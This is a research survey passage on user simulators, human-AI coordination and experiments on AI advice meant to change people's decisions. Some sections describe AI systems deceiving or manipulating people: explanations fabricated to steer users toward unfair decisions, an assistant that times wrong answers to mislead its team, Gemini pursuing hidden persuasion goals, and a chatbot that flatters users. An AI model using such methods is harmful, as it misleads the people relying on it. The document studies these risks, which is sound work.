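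A sales agent trained on these simulated customers would probably learn to apply pressure, because they stay and consider the offer when many real customers would leave. This error in the simulation would make the agent less effective and more unpleasant to deal with.

### What a better simulator is worth

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small language model, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn.

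| Assistant | Compared with | Share of choices it won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | Untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | Untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | Assistant trained with the role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

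Developers who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have thought that training had worked well, because the assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Yet people liked the assistant no better than before, so the gain depended on the simulator. A test with the other simulator gave some warning of this, since the assistant scored 72.9 there, while the one trained on real messages scored 82.5. The assistant trained on real messages also scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator, which was not used in its training.

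Making the role-playing more realistic helped somewhat. On a benchmark built from real requests, an assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the simulator real opening messages and a range of personalities raised this to 61.3%, and training it on real messages instead raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model as the simulator improved the result significantly further, to 75.0%, only when the simulator had been trained on real messages.

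Suh and colleagues trained very small assistants and tested them with people only on writing, so the size of the benefit may differ for larger assistants or other tasks. Their best simulator follows the recipe of an earlier model, UserLM-8B, which scored only 62.0 in the τ-bench study. Playing a customer requires following detailed instructions, which matters less in open-ended conversation, so a simulator that is useful for one task may be poor for another.

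Some differences between simulated and real users hardly matter. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a robot agent that finds and moves objects, and asks the user which one they mean when it isn't sure. The real user's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's 30.2, but a short answer is usually enough to identify an object, and the agent succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with the real user and 29 with the simulated one.

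### The cooking experiments

Researchers had found the same kind of failure years earlier in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for every soup they serve. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used the game to test *self-play*, which trains an agent with copies of itself. Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake can hurt both players. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects its partner to choose the best option, which would earn them 8, but the partner chooses badly and they get 1, the worst possible result.

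Agents trained by self-play acted as if people shared their habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept going round in one direction and colliding with their human partners until the partners gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their partners filled the other.

The researchers also trained a network to imitate recorded human play, then trained an agent with this simulated person as its partner. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agents. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The simulated person had made the self-play agents look worse than they were, unlike the simulated customers in τ-bench, who made the agent look better than it was.

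An agent that planned with an explicit model of its partner did well when the model was exact, but got stuck in loops when given a model trained on different recordings. The agents trained by trial and error were fragile too. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even those trained with the simulated person could stop making progress in the simplest kitchen if someone put plates on several counters.

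Carroll and colleagues considered whether the simulated person had helped only because it behaved less predictably than a copy of the agent. They thought this unlikely, but a later experiment showed that variety alone can help a lot. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. This gave them a pool of partners with different habits and levels of skill. In tests with 114 people, an agent trained with this pool outscored self-play agents and an agent trained with a simulated person. Training without the weaker partners reduced the agent's deliveries with a simulated person from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

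A varied pool of simulated partners can still leave out what some people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every partner in the pool makes it. An agent trained with that pool then spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to generate new partners by blending the styles of existing ones. They used a few dozen recordings of human play to make those partners play more like people. In tests with 80 people, an agent trained with these partners beat the best earlier methods by 60% and 43% in two difficult kitchens. In the more complex kitchen, the best earlier method was training with a simulated person, so human data became more valuable as the number of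 possible strategies grew. The new method still depended on the original partners, and when none of them used tomatoes, the generated ones didn't either.

Most of these agents had trained in the same kitchens where people later tested them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They also trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. In a study with 73 people, it outscored five earlier methods in two kitchens it had not trained in, even though four of the five had trained there. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

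### Robots that plan to influence people

The cooking agents mostly tried to fit in with their partners, but a robot can also plan to change what a person does. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) calls a robot's policy influential if it gets more reward than the robot's original policy and makes the person behave differently. The definition doesn't require the person to benefit. A robot working close to people may plan on someone moving out of the way, which is dangerous if the person stays put.

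*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) addresses this danger with a method called SLIDE. In the paper's simulation, a robot and a person reach for objects on a table with two mugs and two bottles. The person prefers not to reach for the same kind of object as the robot, so if the robot heads for a bottle, the person tends to switch to a mug.

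A neural network predicts several ways the person might move in response to the robot's plan, with a probability for each. The robot then trains against an opponent that tries to cause a collision or keep it from its goal, but that can only move in ways the network considers likely enough. Ordinary worst-case planning lets the opponent make any movement that is physically possible. The results over 1,000 trials were:

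| Method | Simulated person | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Gives way | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst-case planning | Gives way | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions that ignore the robot's plan | Gives way | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Gives way | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE | Stubborn | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Adversarial | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

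SLIDE was about a quarter faster than worst-case planning. It had 19 collisions instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance.

The stubborn person never switched objects, and SLIDE did as well as before even though the network's training data contained no such behaviour. Pandya and colleagues think this is because the robot never relied on a single prediction. As long as one of the likely predictions roughly matched what the stubborn person did, the robot had already practised against it. A rough match was enough because the robot only needed to know which movements to guard against, not which one would happen. In one trial, it first tried to get the person to switch, then gave up and took a different object.

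The adversarial person went for whichever object the robot seemed to be targeting. This was the opposite of what the network had learned to predict, so the person sometimes moved in ways the robot had not prepared for, and collisions doubled. The researchers had written the rules for every simulated person, so these tests show that the robot can cope with two kinds of surprise, but not how it would perform with real people.

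### Remedies and their costs

The treatment example shows how some of the remedies compare. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and doesn't know whether their adherence is 0.9 or 0.5. As before, the full treatment is worth 8 per patient if adherence is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.5, while the milder one is worth 4 either way.

| Approach | Total if adherence is 0.9 | Total if adherence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
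| Assume 0.9 | 800 | 0 |
| Measure adherence correctly first | 800 | 400 |
| Plan for the worst case | 400 | 400 |
| Try the full treatment on 20 patients, then decide | 800 | 320 |

Measuring first gives the best results, but it has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Collecting the data can be expensive and intrusive, and the data can go out of date as people adapt to the system. Models of users in conversation are improving quickly. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a trained simulator scored 94.0 on a measure of how faithfully it reproduces users' behaviour, compared with 80.6 for the best alternative, Claude Opus 5. However, good averages can hide poor results for some groups. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that simulators are less faithful for some demographic groups and dialects. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns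 that assistants work poorly for under-represented users if they are trained on simulators that are less diverse than real users. It reports that giving the simulator a description of each user improves fidelity.

A robot can also improve its model of people as it works, but doing so can involve influencing them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal what they want.

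A more accurate model of how people react makes a system less likely to fail with real people but no less manipulative, because the model also better predicts which people will give in to pressure.

Training with varied partners needs less human data. In the clinic, a system trained on simulated patients with both levels of adherence could learn the strategy in the last row by itself, if it had data on how earlier patients reacted. This training mostly requires computation, and Strouse and colleagues warn that complex tasks might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. Their method also requires a known reward, so it doesn't help with errors in the system's model of what people want.

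Worst-case planning requires only a range of possible behaviour, but it gives up some performance in exchange for a guarantee, as does advice designed to stay fair whichever recommendations people follow. In the clinic, it gives up 400 when patients are reliable. The wider the range, the more performance is lost. In simulations, *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) found that a robot became more cautious when its predictions of a person's position were more spread out. Narrowing the range reduces the loss, but the guarantee fails if real behaviour falls outside the range, as happened with the adversarial person at the table.

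A system that becomes cautious only when its predictions fail avoids this loss the rest of the time. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a robot could use SLIDE while its predictions are accurate and switch to worst-case planning when they are not, although they have not tested this. The system still does harm before it switches. In the clinic, the first 20 patients lose 4 each, for a total of 80, but a robot arm may have no time to recover from its first bad prediction. The switch also depends on people doing something unexpected. A patient who is frightened by a false warning and finishes the treatment has reacted as predicted, so the system would not become more cautious.

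## Experiments on advice framed to change decisions

Some researchers have recorded how people use an AI's advice, fitted a model to the records, used the model to adjust the advice, and tested whether the adjusted advice changed the decisions of new participants. Others have compared ways of presenting advice without fitting a model.

### Overstating the AI's confidence

AI advice often comes with a confidence level, such as "80% sure". Engineers normally try to calibrate it, so that it matches how often the AI is right. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people make better decisions when the stated confidence is higher than the AI's accuracy justifies. The idea resembles shaded advice, in which an adviser exaggerates because people will only partly follow the advice.

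Participants answered questions by moving a pointer along a scale. Each end stood for certainty in one of two answers, and the middle stood for not knowing. They then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move their pointer. Confidence raised their pay when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. Each of the four tasks had 32 questions:

| Task | What people judged | Accuracy of people alone | Accuracy of the advice |
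|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Which of two periods a painting came from | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Cities | Which of two US cities a photo showed | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | Whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Census | A person's income level, from details such as age and education | 70.1% | 78.1% |

The "AI" was really the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

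Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their behaviour model to the answers of 246 people. People left their answer unchanged about half the time, so the model has two steps. One small neural network predicts whether a person will react to the advice, and another predicts how far they will then move the pointer. Both networks use the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the advice matches the person's initial answer, and personal details such as age and education.

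The researchers then searched for the change in stated confidence that would make people's predicted final answers most accurate. If A is the logarithm of the odds that the AI gives its preferred answer, the altered confidence is

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. If both are 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer always stays the same. The search produced a large β, so even the AI's least certain answers looked fairly confident.

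In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, the altered confidence improved final accuracy in nearly every task, with larger gains for art and cities. The researchers then tested the same alteration on those two tasks with 50 people in the UK per task. Final accuracy was higher than with the original confidence by 8.5 percentage points for art and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the data from the two countries.

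A simple calculation helps explain the pattern. Suppose that someone who is right a fraction h of the time alone adopts the AI's answer on a random share f of the questions, and that the AI is right a fraction a of the time. Their final accuracy is

h + f(a − h).

If overstated confidence raises f by 0.2, accuracy rises by 5.3 percentage points for art and 3.4 for cities, but only 1.6 for census and 1.1 for sarcasm. On this account, almost anything that made people rely more on a much better adviser would improve their accuracy.

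A further test on the art task, with 100 participants split about evenly among four versions of the advice, supports this reading. One version gave every answer the same very high confidence, so participants could not use confidence to tell which answers to doubt. After the researchers adjusted for differences in participants' initial answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this version and 28.5 with the fitted one. It rose by 26.5 points when every answer had the same moderate confidence, and by 19.0 with the original confidence. The groups were small, but the fitted model seems to have added little beyond making the AI appear confident.

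Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered advice can mislead people. They present the experiment as a reason to model users when designing AI and write that the methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

### When overconfidence backfires

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result with a similar task in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants said which of three US cities a photo showed, first alone and then with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers chose these levels without fitting them to people's behaviour.

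They ran the experiment twice, with 126 people each time. In the second run, they told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice questions. The table shows how often people adopted wrong advice and how many percentage points the advice added to their accuracy:

| Average stated confidence | Wrong advice adopted, not told | Wrong advice adopted, told | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told |
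|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 32.1% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | 28.2% | 29.1% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 31.6% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Overconfident advice led people to adopt far more wrong answers, and advice with the correct confidence helped them most. The AI in this experiment was only slightly more accurate than the people it advised, who were right about 65% of the time on their own. By the formula above, raising f by 0.2 would add only one point.

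The formula also assumes that people adopt advice at random, and these participants evidently did better than that. If they started near the usual 65% accuracy, they ended at about 77% with the well-calibrated AI. The AI's own accuracy was 70%, so they must have been rejecting some of its mistakes. They rejected fewer when its confidence was overstated. In the art task, by contrast, even people who saw the altered confidence ended at 82.7%, well below the 90.1% they would have got by copying every answer. Overstating confidence therefore seems to help people who undervalue a much better adviser, and to hurt people who already have a fair idea of when to ignore the advice.

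In the experiment by Li and colleagues, overconfidence raised the rate at which people adopted advice from 57% to 70% but made their decisions worse. A designer who measured only adoption would have missed the worse decisions.

### Whether the gains would last

Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants which of their answers were right, so people had little chance to discover that the AI was overconfident. They also assumed in the behaviour model that people don't adapt to the advice over time.

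The second run by Li and colleagues suggests what would happen if people found out that an AI was overconfident. Only 26% of those advised by the overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence by themselves, compared with 74% of those who received the explanation and feedback. The better-informed group adopted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones, so their accuracy was not significantly better. They also thought the AI's answers were less accurate than the uninformed group did, although the answers were right just as often. Learning that the AI exaggerated its confidence seems to have made them trust its answers less.

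This is indirect evidence about the gains Vodrahalli's group found, because overconfidence was already harmful in the photo experiment before anyone learned of it. But if people in the art task reacted the same way, they would start rejecting advice that was right 90% of the time, and the benefit could disappear. The fitted model would then be wrong too, since it would still predict that higher stated confidence brings more reliance. Lucas described this problem for economic policy.

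When people were told about the well-calibrated AI, they trusted it about as much as before. It improved their accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 11.9 when they weren't told, a difference that could easily be chance.

Calibrated confidence isn't a complete protection, because an AI whose confidence is right on average can still be very sure of a particular wrong answer. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI that was right 80% of the time advised four of the five groups:

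| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases the researchers had selected, four times with misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who also saw the confidence were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong with low confidence, but more likely to follow it when it was wrong with high confidence. This happened even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right. Relying on the confidence was still sensible, because it was usually informative and raised their scores overall.

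### Altered explanations

Many AI tools also explain their answers by scoring how much each fact counted. In an income prediction, for example, a degree might count strongly towards a high income and a short working week slightly against it. Standard methods calculate these scores by analyzing the AI. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead chose the scores for their expected effect on the reader.

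The researchers first recorded how 272 people made decisions with AI advice and various explanations. The four tasks were to predict a person's income, predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, detect bias in a text and detect toxic language. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the facts of the case, the AI's answer and the scores in the explanation. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time. A program then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. The scores had to add up to support the AI's answer, but the program never examined the AI, so the scores gave no information about how it had reached that answer.

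In one test, the researchers tried to make people's decisions more accurate. They set the target decision for each case by combining the AI's answer with independent human judgements, which generally did better than either alone. Sometimes the target differed from the AI's answer, so the program had to use an explanation that nominally supported that answer to get people to reject it. In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw these explanations made significantly more accurate decisions than those who saw standard ones. The exception was the toxic language task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

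In another test, the researchers tried to steer people toward decisions that were unfair to particular groups, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They measured fairness by comparing how often people made each kind of error about each group. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures in three tasks, and the evidence was weaker for toxic language. Everyone saw the same AI answers, so an auditor who checked only those answers would have found no difference.

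Li and Yin did not test arbitrarily changed explanations, so the experiment can't show exactly how much the behaviour model contributed. But the same method improved accuracy when aimed at accuracy and reduced fairness when aimed at unfair decisions, and arbitrary changes would be unlikely to do both. These results are therefore better evidence that a response model is effective than the experiment on confidence, where a crude exaggeration worked about as well as the fitted one.

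Participants rated the altered explanations as no less useful, transparent or trustworthy than the standard ones. However, each participant saw only one kind and was asked about its quality, not whether it was genuine, so the ratings don't show that nobody could have detected the changes. They do suggest that a company could not rely on user satisfaction surveys to find out that someone had tampered with its explanations.

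### An assistant that works against its team

A response model can also help an assistant whose goal is to make people fail. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played a trivia game, each team with an AI assistant. In each round, team members divided points among one another and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer, and the team scored the points it had given to correct answers.

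For 10 rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time and did nothing to mislead the team. In the other 15, it used a model of the team's trust to choose when to give a wrong answer. Thirteen teams had an assistant whose model was learned from data, and their scores fell significantly (p < 0.01). The other 12 had an assistant whose model was based on psychological theory, and the drop in their scores was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two kinds of assistant was significant (p < 0.05).

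Musaffar and colleagues compared the later rounds with the first ten. No team had a reliable assistant throughout, so part of the drop may have had another cause, such as fatigue. The difference between the two assistants is more informative, since both were designed to do harm. The learned model more accurately predicted how teams would divide their points, and the assistant that used it did more damage.

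Teams learned to give less weight to the AI's answers, but only after losing points by relying on them. Trivia makes this easy to learn because players see the correct answer after each round. The same feedback made the attack possible, since the assistant's model relied on records of who had been right. The researchers expect the method to be largely ineffective in real work, where feedback is often late or ambiguous.

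### AI analyses of clinical questions

Wording can influence people even when no one has optimized it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change their answer. Across 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7% for first answers to 57.5% for final answers.

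On average across the eight models, people changed their answer in 27.58% of trials. This figure includes every change, whether it helped or not:

| Change after reading the analysis | Average share of all trials |
|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 17.3% |
| From one wrong answer to another | About 7.5% |
| From right to wrong | 2.81% |
| All changes | 27.58% |

The paper's measure of harm, 2.81%, looks small partly because it is a share of all trials, including those where people started with a wrong answer and so could not switch from right to wrong. Among people who were right at first, 5.6% switched to a wrong answer when the model was right and 10.3% did so when the model was wrong. The harmful share of all trials ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a version of a small Llama model.

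Neither figure measures the effect of wording alone, because participants also read the model's facts, reasoning and conclusion, and nobody read a neutral version of the same analysis for comparison. Many of the changes may have been sensible reactions to new information.

People's written reasons suggest that emphasis mattered in some cases. One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other problem, then switched to a wrong answer because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. But in 58.9% of the classified reasons, people had deferred to the AI as an authority, which might have happened with any wording.

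To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues had the eight models write up the same set of facts, then tested the text on two simulated readers. One language model played both, with instructions to decide rationally in one role and to show common human biases in the other. The two readers' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on text from the larger models, but the rational reader did 3.0 to 6.4 points better on text from the three smallest. This suggests that smaller models' wording is more likely to trigger human biases, but the biased reader was itself a language model following instructions. It remains unknown how much the wording alone would affect real clinicians' decisions.

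### Conversations with a hidden goal

A chatbot can also adapt its arguments during a conversation. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. Some then talked with the language model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while others read a set of cards. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it.

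In every conversation, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to put more money in the riskier fund. Researchers explicitly told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. Other participants talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and that researchers had told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The cards also argued for one side, so comparing them with the conversations shows what a conversation adds to one-sided text.

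The researchers measured two changes in belief and two kinds of action. The actions were signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser, and giving up some of the payment for taking part in order to donate, invest or try a supplement:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew stronger | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative version did best | The version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards |
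| Belief reversed | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The manipulative version beat the other two |
| Agreed to a petition or consultation | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

The weak results on health may reflect the experiment as much as people's resistance. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics, perhaps because of its safety training. DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), notes that results in this controlled setting do not necessarily predict what happens outside it.

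Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action, even though their existing beliefs grew stronger less often. The researchers pooled the experimental conditions for these comparisons, so the results show that people in different countries changed their beliefs and acted at different rates, but not whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed by country.

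### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

The DeepMind researchers also used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% from the other. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's beliefs about policy.

Some tactics may not work. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way if the model appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

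Another explanation is that the measure of success counts every change toward the model's goal, whether the participant was convinced by a good argument or gave in to pressure. The version without manipulative instructions could therefore have succeeded mostly through ordinary persuasion. The paper cites earlier large experiments in which the amount of factual information in an AI's messages affected political opinions more than personalization or model size did.

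A developer who reduced manipulative tactics from 30.3% of a model's replies to 8.8% would be treating people better, but might not reduce the model's influence over them. If the developer measured only influence, the two versions might look the same. This is why *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* recommends measuring both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it influences people.

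Simulated participants would have misled the researchers here too, because both versions used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

### Popular advice that left donations unchanged

People can think highly of advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the advisers. The researchers gave the AI no target and did not ask it to persuade anyone.

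Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The differences were about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Donations did not differ significantly:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90–29.70 |
| Another person | £28.30 | £24.50–32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20–34.50 |

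The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The figures are compatible with AI advice reducing the average donation by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or raising it by about £1. The researchers' own statistical analysis found only weak evidence that AI advice made no difference.

The content of the advice helps explain the small difference. When the AI suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversation, it moved toward what the person already wanted. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them.

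Maier and colleagues also found that people who saw their adviser as more agreeable tended to see it as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. A flattering chatbot might therefore look harmless in a user survey. It might also have little effect on what people do, because it mostly endorses decisions they have already made.

### What explains the different results

Some experiments left more room for influence than others. In the art task, people were often wrong and the advice was usually right, so following it more often helped. In the donation experiment, people had already stated how much they wanted to give, and that amount strongly predicted their final decision. Few participants could have had firm views about the invented investment funds, which may be one reason the AI did so well in finance. But it did much worse with the supplements, which were also invented,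 so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

The effect of AI advice also depends on what people must give up. On public policy, conversations with Gemini changed people's beliefs and got them to sign petitions, but did not clearly increase donations. In finance, Gemini did get more people to commit money, but they were investing it in the hope of a profit. An experiment that measures only people's opinions, or how much they like the advice, may therefore overestimate how much the advice affects decisions that require them to give something up.

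Most participants had only a small payment at stake, and none of the clinical decisions affected a patient. Higher stakes could make people check advice more carefully. Li and colleagues suggest that people may decide more cautiously in medicine and the military, but that a miscalibrated AI could also do more harm there. Researchers cannot ethically test the effect of higher stakes by misleading doctors about real patients.

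Optimization is the hardest factor to assess, because no experiment compared optimized and ordinary advice across all these tasks. The AI in the donation study had no goal, and Gemini had one but had not been trained on how participants reacted. The experiments that did fit a model of people's reactions changed decisions in the intended direction. But they mostly used tasks with a correct answer and gave advice as a number, a set of scores or a choice from a list, which is much easier to model than a conversation.

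Within that group, a better model of people helped most when the system had to treat different cases differently to achieve its aim. Exaggerating a good adviser's confidence in every case was enough to make people rely on it more. But a system had to predict how people would react to each message to bias decisions against one group of people, or to mislead a team without losing its trust too soon. A crude rule would probably have done much worse at either task.

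All of these experiments fitted their models in advance or over a few rounds, and most participants took part only once. A company with a popular product could keep updating its model as users learned. This might preserve its influence for longer than the experiment on disclosed overconfidence suggests, although users would also have more time to lose trust in the company.

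## Field evidence from feeds, search and chatbots

Field studies follow people while they use their own accounts and type their own searches. If researchers randomly assign people to one of two versions of a product, a later difference between the groups shows that the product changed what people did. It seldom shows why the product produced the outputs it did. Suppose the users of a feed become angrier. The same difference would appear whether the feed predicted that angry posts would get more replies, the owner chose to promote such posts, or angry people simply posted more often.

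To show that a response model caused a change, someone has to alter the model or the objective it serves and keep the rest of the product the same. Companies can do this because they control the product and hold the data. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), for example, describes a simulator of likes, shares, dislikes and comments built from 2.5 million users' logs. Outside researchers usually have to compare whole feeds or rearrange a page inside the user's browser.

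### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, each compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

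| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

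Every change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Across all the questions about policy and current news combined, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Neither turning it on nor turning it off affected which party people identified with or their hostility toward the other side. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

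A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

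Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as one would expect if X ranked posts by predicted engagement. But the experiment compared whole feeds, so it cannot show whether the political tilt came from those predictions or from another choice by the company. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results depend on the platform owner's preferences. They also cite earlier research that found a tilt toward right-wing content when the platform introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different owners.

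Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but did not measurably change how satisfied users said they were with their lives. A company that judged the feed by engagement would still call this a success.

### Why turning an algorithm off may change little

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. This result contradicts the X experiment only if turning an algorithm off undoes the effect of turning it on.

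Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect, because people still see posts from the accounts they followed while it was on. Those who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, conservative accounts would have made up roughly 24% of the posts in their chronological feeds, compared with 15% for people who had never switched. These figures come from the small group who ran the browser extension, so they are less certain than the survey results.

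In the Meta experiment, as in half of the X experiment, people gave up an algorithm they were already using, and neither found a change in attitudes. The results are compatible, but they don't show that Meta's algorithms had influenced people earlier. Studies in which people stopped using Facebook altogether fit the explanation somewhat better, since leaving also removes the followed accounts, and one such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization.

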